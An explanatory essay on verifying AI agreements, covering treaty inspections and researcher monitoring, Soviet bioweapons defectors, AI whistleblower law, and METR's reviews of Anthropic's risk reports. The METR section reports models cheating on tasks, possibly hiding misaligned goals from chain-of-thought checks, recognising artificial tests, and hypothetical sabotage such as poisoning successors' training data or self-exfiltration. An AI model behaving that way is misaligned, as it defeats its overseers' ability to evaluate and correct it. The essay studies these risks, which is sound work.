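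American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could observe to prevent misconduct. Its presence would protect honest researchers, but someone working on a secret state project is unlikely to reveal it in front of that state's officials. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests holding interviews on neutral ground, which would reduce this problem.

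Scher's follow-up paper adds lie detectors, whose results would only prompt further investigation. Most alarms would probably be false, as in the National Research Council's example of screening for spies.

Officials would also monitor where these researchers work. Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* adds their "whereabouts", a word missing from the November draft. Employment records provide only indirect evidence of a hidden project. If a dozen specialists in training methods left their jobs within a few months and none turned up at a known employer, investigators would have a reason to look for one, but the specialists might also have retired or changed fields.

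The draft treaty's precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The center kept in touch with the scientists and offered them jobs. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers, since the treaty would put some of them out of work.

Monitoring people because of what they know is a serious intrusion, and a government could use the records against its critics. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian state. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They also argue that narrow legal authority, transparency and international control would limit abuse. The first argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely to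 arrive soon. The authority may also be hard to keep narrow. The November draft promises "non-invasive measures", but the follow-up's list of 28 possible mechanisms includes monitoring software on work devices, secured offices without personal phones, and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression.

The draft would also place full-time auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research, and in companies that used to do such research. US nuclear power plants have resident inspectors in a similar role. An auditor at the compiler company could attend meetings, read the test results and notice if engineers kept returning to the same AI training program. These observations would be much better evidence than a proposal, but they would cover only the projects auditors can see at the organisations where they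 work.

Companies would worry about American or Chinese auditors learning their secrets. To address this, an AI system could read the code and report to inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also considers written assurances from at least five employees in different divisions. These would be cheap, but he expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

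### Unapproved methods in training runs

Inspectors could also find traces of hidden research in the training runs that the treaty allows. For any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only approved techniques from a list. Repeating samples of the run, as in the checks on computing clusters, could confirm that the developer used the submitted code.

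An unlisted technique would be physical evidence that someone had done restricted research, whatever the staff said in interviews. It would not show who had done the research or when, and an honest team might have found the technique by accident or before the treaty began.

The check makes sense because a hidden team may have enough chips to develop a method but not enough to exploit it. The team would be tempted to use a large monitored cluster, where inspectors could recognise the new method. But the inspectors would learn nothing if the team did all its training on secret chips, or kept each declared run below 10²² FLOP.

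Testers might also find that a model is more capable than expected from its declared training. Scher treats this only as a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot yet predict capabilities well and models can increasingly detect testing.

### How many people would need watching

Interviews and employment checks are practical only if the number of relevant people is fairly small. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They give these rough figures:

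| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from adding up the contributors named for six leading models, 2,708 in all, and allowing for companies that do not publish such lists. It is a fair estimate of how many people do the work now, but is less useful for estimating how many could, because conference attendees and able software engineers can learn to do it.

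The ban would be especially hard to enforce against small teams. Scher's follow-up cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

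The authors reply that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. They also expect criminal penalties to deter most people. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even so, according to the draft, a few researchers with ordinary hardware might still pursue a different approach to AI. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

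He also said that counting researchers makes sense only while people, rather than AI systems, do most of the research. That is already becoming less true as AI systems take on a growing share of the work at leading companies. The estimate of tens of thousands may still be right for people who can direct frontier research, but it is becoming less useful for judging how many secret projects the world could support, because each project needs fewer such people.

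Smaller teams also have fewer potential witnesses. Suppose each member of a secret project independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. With 100 members, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If AI systems replace 90 of them, that chance falls to 18%.

Inspectors would then have to look for AI systems doing the banned research. Data centres could use automated classifiers to check models' prompts and outputs. Monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But users could disguise the work, and because running a model takes relatively few chips, the method would give real confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

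Scher would also try to stop developers from building models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. Such a rule would not remove models that people have already downloaded. In 2025 the draft's authors thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence by themselves, but warned that their plan would become harder to verify the longer governments waited. Once a freely available model can do the research, a secret project needs only that model and some unmonitored chips, and a register of researchers would not reveal it.

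## The Soviet biological weapons programme and its defectors

Under the proposed AI treaty, inspectors would interview researchers, but interviews are useful only if someone who knows about a secret project is willing to talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years behind a partly genuine civilian organisation, and outsiders learned its scale and purpose largely from two scientists who defected.

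The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspection system. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Britain's draft included on-site checks and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both from the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its existing weapons programme. The programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in March 1975. Members later began to exchange annual declarations, in which the Soviet Union admitted only to defensive work, according to slides on Leitenberg's research from the University of Maryland (2013).

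### A partly true cover story

Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) puts it at 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff at its height, with another 15,000 people in military facilities. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, said in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999) that he was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities when he left. The two estimates may describe different years.

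Biopreparat did some real civilian research, so its stated purpose was partly true, but according to Davis this was never much more than 15% of the activity at any site. What employees were told depended on their clearance. Some were told that their institute did civilian work, and others that it secretly developed defences against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance were told that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, that was 30 of 4,200 staff, although one senior scientist thought that any adult would have guessed.

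Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when anthrax broke out near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) argued that this explanation did not fit reports of aircraft spraying decontaminant on rooftops. The agency concluded that the laboratory had leaked anthrax and that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme.

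It was right on both points but wrong on some details. It listed mycotoxins (poisons made by fungi) among the weapons, but Leitenberg found that the Soviet Union never produced them. The weapons factories it described belonged to the Ministry of Defence. It also acknowledged that peaceful and military research on disease are "virtually indistinguishable", so evidence of research could not settle the matter.

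Suspicion led to little action. Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that Britain and the United States had an impressive collection of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that it took a defector to get their leaders' attention.

### What Pasechnik and Alibek added

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a huge effort to engineer more dangerous germs. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he said his institute had worked on cruise missiles that would spray germs, and his team had made an airborne form of plague that could survive outside the laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

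Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. He knew less than Pasechnik about the Leningrad institute but much more about Biopreparat as a whole. He had also been on the Soviet side during the first foreign inspections, and he confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the inspectors.

Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show which germs scientists were altering inside them or why. The Soviet declarations were false, so they didn't help either. Pasechnik and Alibek could explain what the work was for, which institute did what, and how the cover stories fitted together.

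### How others checked their accounts

Bill Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, debriefed Alibek for the US government, as NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* recounts. A specialist like Patrick could ask technical questions that an impostor would struggle to answer. Analysts also compared the defectors' accounts with satellite images and other intelligence.

The two men's accounts supported each other but were not fully independent. Both men came from Biopreparat, and Alibek presumably knew the main accusations before he defected, because he had delivered the official Soviet reply to a joint British and American protest in May 1990 that drew on Pasechnik's information. In his memoirs he called the reply "a lie from beginning to end".

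Soviet internal papers provide better corroboration. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published memos that a Communist Party official had kept. They show ministers debating how much to conceal. They also include a letter about the programme that Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev the day after the protest. Officials wrote these papers for one another while denying the illegal programme abroad, so they had no reason to invent it, though they had reasons to play it down. Hoffman notes that Zaikov's letter was selective. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the programme had existed.

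Scientists could also check the Sverdlovsk story without relying on a defector. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the military laboratory on one day in April 1979, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced.

### What the visits found

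A British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The team chose them partly because Pasechnik knew them well, but months of negotiation had given the hosts time to clean up. Kelly, who took part in every visit, describes these encounters:

| Site | What the visitors met with | What officials told them |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | No access to plague laboratories and some test chambers | The areas were under quarantine |
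| Koltsovo (Vector) | Technical staff who admitted to smallpox research | Senior officials contradicted the staff |
| Leningrad | Chambers for testing aerosols and explosions | They were for agricultural projects |
| Leningrad | Enclosed milling machines | They were for grinding salt |

Each piece of equipment had a possible civilian use. A factory can grind salt in an enclosed mill, but enclosure makes more sense for a powder that would harm the workers. The visitors had to base their case on such mismatches between the equipment and the explanation given for it. At other sites in 1993 and 1994, they found large production lines in hardened buildings, stricter containment than the current work needed, and space for filling weapons. Kelly says the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites but never produced a "smoking gun".

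The same ambiguity helped the Soviet side make its own accusations. When Soviet inspectors toured former American weapons sites in December 1991, they saw derelict filling lines and storage bunkers, and claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed capability. Russian inspectors later visited a company in Liverpool that they suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and it satisfied the inspectors because it gave them access and had nothing to hide.

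Access in Russia was more limited. At some places the hosts defined a "site" by its legal boundaries, so the visitors could not enter neighbouring buildings without giving up a visit elsewhere. The talks collapsed before anyone inspected the military laboratories. In 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main ones were still closed to outsiders, who did not know whether or when the programme had ended.

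### What the defectors could not settle

Most of what historians know about the programme comes from former Biopreparat staff. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). As a result, almost nothing is known about how the Soviet military meant to use the weapons (Carus 2014, *Book Review*).

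This gap has allowed a doubtful claim to spread. Davis, a former British intelligence official who was on the 1991 inspection team, wrote that intercontinental missiles carrying plague were ready for launch before 1985. Alibek also spoke publicly of such missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for them, and says that the claim does not appear in Alibek's debriefings. Leitenberg has the better case, because Alibek's questioners would surely have recorded something so important. Alibek's reliability on Biopreparat does not establish what he said about the military's missiles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons for AI agreements, still repeats the missile claim as fact.

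### Curveball

A few years later, American intelligence relied on a witness whose story was false. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries, and that he had worked on these laboratories. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the claim to the United Nations as an eyewitness account. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month.

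The story was plausible because Iraq had produced biological weapons before 1991 and, as Kelly notes, had hidden the programme until a defector exposed it. Al-Janabi also gave many technical details. But Germany did not let American intelligence question him, and only one American official met him before the war.

Satellite images cast doubt on his account by showing a wall across the route he said the lorries used, but analysts explained the wall away as a possible Iraqi deception. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the American case for the mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on him. Powell also cited a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. In an interview with Middlebury, Zilinskas recalls seeing at once that parts of Powell's presentation made no sense. He says Powell apparently had not consulted State Department experts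 who had been weapons inspectors in Iraq.

After the invasion, American investigators learned that al-Janabi had lost his job at about the time he claimed to have started work on the lorries. Soldiers found two trailers that the CIA at first described as mobile weapons plants, but investigators later concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. Al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

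### What counts as corroboration

A second witness adds much less if both got the story from the same place. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret project exists, and a certain kind of witness would report it 80% of the time if it did and 10% of the time if it did not. One report multiplies the odds by 80/10, or 8:

odds after one report = (10/90) × 8 = 0.89, a probability of 47%

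odds after two independent reports = (10/90) × 8 × 8 = 7.1, a probability of 88%

If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 47%, so an investigator has to ask how each witness knows what they report and has to keep the witnesses from comparing accounts.

Other evidence can be more independent than another person's memory. Suppose an engineer says an AI company skipped a safety test before releasing a model. An investigator could look for time-stamped test results and messages about the decision, preferably in copies the company could not have edited. Records from a cloud provider might show whether the test ran. Testers could also run the test on the released model, which would show whether the model passes now but not whether anyone tested it before release.

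The investigator should also say in advance what evidence would count against the engineer's story. The wall in Iraq was such evidence, but analysts treated it as a sign of deception and so missed the chance to correct their mistake.

### Legal protection for AI witnesses

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has given AI staff specific whistleblower protection since it took effect in January 2026. It applies only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company below that threshold is exempt even if its models are just as capable.

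SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovered a danger while doing other work might not qualify, and neither would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but only when they report suspected breaches of the law.

The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and this protection formally began in August 2026. The EU's AI Office had already opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to create similar federal protection.

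| | SB 53 | EU law | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
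| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and the public in some circumstances | Federal authorities, Congress or supervisors |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee worried about a smaller danger would have to show that the company had broken a rule. EU law covers a much broader list of people, but a European employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. EU law would probably do little for someone fired in San Francisco.

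Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also give the employees covered by SB 53 a channel for anonymous internal reports, and tell them each month what the company has done about their reports. This could help a company correct a mistake quickly, but outsiders may never hear of the mistake.

SB 53 offers no reward for information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests paying for verified reports, as the US financial regulator does. In one case three people shared $83 million for information about the bank Merrill Lynch. Large rewards also attract false reports, which makes checking more important.

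### Disclosures from AI companies

The best-known disclosure came in May 2024, when the news site Vox published documents showing that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, had expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

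The next month Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this. After publication, it corroborated his account against its own interest, confirming that some tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

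In July 2024 the same newspaper, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The company had told its staff and board but not the public. All three disclosures reached outsiders through the press, and SB 53 does not protect employees who talk to journalists.

### How much silence proves

If nobody reports a secret project, an investigator can conclude very little unless many people would have known about it. In the earlier example of a secret AI project, the chance of at least one report was 87% with 100 members and 18% with ten. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that such a project exists. If nobody reports it, that chance falls to about 1.5% for a project with 100 members, but only to about 8% for one with ten.

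Even the first figure is too reassuring, because it assumes that people decide independently. The Soviet programme had about 65,000 staff by Davis's estimates. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of informing the West, we would expect six or seven to have done so. Yet no senior insider is known to have defected until 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. Most staff did not know the whole truth, the KGB controlled communications at every institute, and few people could leave the country.

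An AI engineer can leave the country or call a journalist. But colleagues at one company may all have signed the same confidentiality agreement, hold shares that would lose value in a scandal, and fear the company's lawyers, so their silences are not independent of one another either. Wasil, Reed and colleagues add that a determined violator could stop staff from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a partial remedy.

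From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports employees make under SB 53. A low number would be hard to interpret without knowing how many employees the law covers and whether they believe it would protect them.

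## METR's outside reviews of Anthropic

Unlike witnesses, who can report on an AI company without its permission, outside reviewers need the company to show them its confidential evidence. Anthropic has repeatedly shown such evidence to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California.

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Several concern misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

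| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agrees |
| March 2026 | The same is true of Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees, but finds several supporting arguments weak |
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agrees, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
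| October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low | Agrees as a best guess, but finds the report far from adequate |
| November 2026 | AI makes Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast | Finds that the report understated the acceleration |

METR accepted Anthropic's risk rating in its first four reviews, but it grew less satisfied with the evidence each time. Alongside its fifth review, it published a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

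### The 2025 pilot

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined nine ways a misaligned model acting on its own might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. They argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

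According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, including passages cut from the public version, a draft critique by an internal team, and sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and in calls.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a capability and that nobody had seen it deliberately do badly in tests. Anthropic answered with declarations, one of which turned out to be doubtful.

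One exchange between METR and Anthropic concerned the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out without giving them up. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

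METR's main remaining disagreement was about the same problem. It thought Opus 4 could have learned to act on bad goals without writing about them, in which case Anthropic's tests might not detect those goals. METR considered this unlikely and thought the model was too limited to pose a significant risk of sabotage.

To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, so that their accounts would be independent of the company's. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by publication. That person's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's, but one interview is weak evidence for a whole checklist. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing behind its models had grown.

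An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report, but METR also added others to the list, so the counts are not directly comparable. Some of a review's benefit can therefore come before publication, where readers do not see it.

### Weaker evidence for stronger models

For the next review, Anthropic again shared its full report and internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks several objections as resolved by private correspondence. Readers usually learn what the objection was and that METR was satisfied, but cannot always see the evidence.

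Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, it said the experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR objected most to the tests for misalignment. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected models to be able to recognise. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. METR found 19 runs on its own tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had not used the same equipment or the same checks for cheating with both models. METR said it was "uncertain"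 about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 staff. According to Anthropic, none of them believed that the model could be made into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after a follow-up. They may have misread the question, but following up only with people who gave the worrying answer could only reduce the number who gave it. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and was unsure how much this mattered.

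A staff survey was also a weak point of the section on automated research that METR reviewed in May 2026. That section relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this evidence as internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, and says METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic.

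METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and no one had publicly reported it doing so. In March, METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence does not exist for a model that only its developer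 has used.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the previous six months. In it, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

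In this review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

A low rating based on the models' limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain. How long they might remain depends on how fast the models are improving, which METR was investigating at the same time.

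### The speed of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* covers work that METR staff did at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included:

- benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released
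- the computing used for training, and measures of how efficiently Anthropic used it
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code staff had written and the company's spending on AI agents
- staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance on the scope of the interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

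The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI created to track capabilities across benchmarks. METR estimated that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

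METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is wider than the statistical interval, presumably because METR also had to judge whether the index measures progress fairly.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

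METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that the figure is very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

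The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure from a few months earlier, when staff were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster:

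overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

In this hypothetical project, staff could truthfully report a twelvefold gain even though the research sped up less than twofold. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's estimate but only weak evidence for it.

### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a document describing that model and its tests. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic, which gave METR code names for these models, had finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

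The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new scores made more difference to the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old pace. The internal models' scores do not fit that account.

Reviewers' access matters most before a model is released, because anyone can test it afterward. A company can have a model for months before general release. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Only a limited set of partners had them in the meantime.

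METR separately reviewed the August report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating its work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position that month was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

That statement does not directly contradict METR's "about twice", because Anthropic compared its pace with the pace it would have had without AI, while METR compared it with the past. On the simple reading of the 80% figure, the current pace would be 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times the pace without AI. METR's data also ran to October. Readers therefore cannot work out from the two headline numbers how far the August report fell short.

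The size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

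The public version still includes the benchmark estimate, so readers can follow that part of the argument. METR also reported no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers can follow much less of the reasoning behind this conclusion. METR was not confident in the conclusion, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

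Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

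This reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would help every competitor. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers of the public version cannot tell which is true. METR can tell because it saw the originals, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The removal of evidence is a problem even for readers who trust METR completely. METR says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. METR's team also disagreed internally. Outsiders who have not seen the evidence cannot weigh it for themselves, so METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

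Redaction had mattered less in the earlier reviews. In March 2026 it affected only five passages of Anthropic's report, and METR said those passages had little influence on its conclusions. The November assessment was harder to publish because competitors would most like to have the evidence on what makes AI research faster.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks legislators should want to see the full report. If they kept it confidential, more people could check METR's reasoning without revealing its contents to other developers.

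### If a developer wanted to cheat

When METR published the 2025 pilot, it warned that its practices at the time would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. The developer could give false answers on the checklist or leave a troubling experiment out of the material it provided. METR could catch a false answer if a document or an employee contradicted it, but an omission is harder to catch because METR would need a reason to ask about the missing experiment.

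METR's follow-up question led to a correction of the doubtful answer about training pressure, which is encouraging. But Anthropic found the evidence by investigating itself, and a company that meant to deceive its reviewers could have repeated the first answer.

Anthropic has also had some control over what METR publishes. In 2025 a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. In March 2026 Anthropic had a general power to veto publication but did not use it, although METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

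Money is less of a concern, because METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. AI companies do give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. A company could withdraw this after a harsh review, so METR has some reason to stay on good terms. Even so, METR does not seem to have been soft on Anthropic. Its reviews of May and October 2026 were severe, and Anthropic granted wider access in October.

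### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

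METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but may publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

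The arrangement should help most with completeness. An evaluator with an employee's access can look through internal records and hear about experiments from the people who ran them. Anthropic is also encouraging staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

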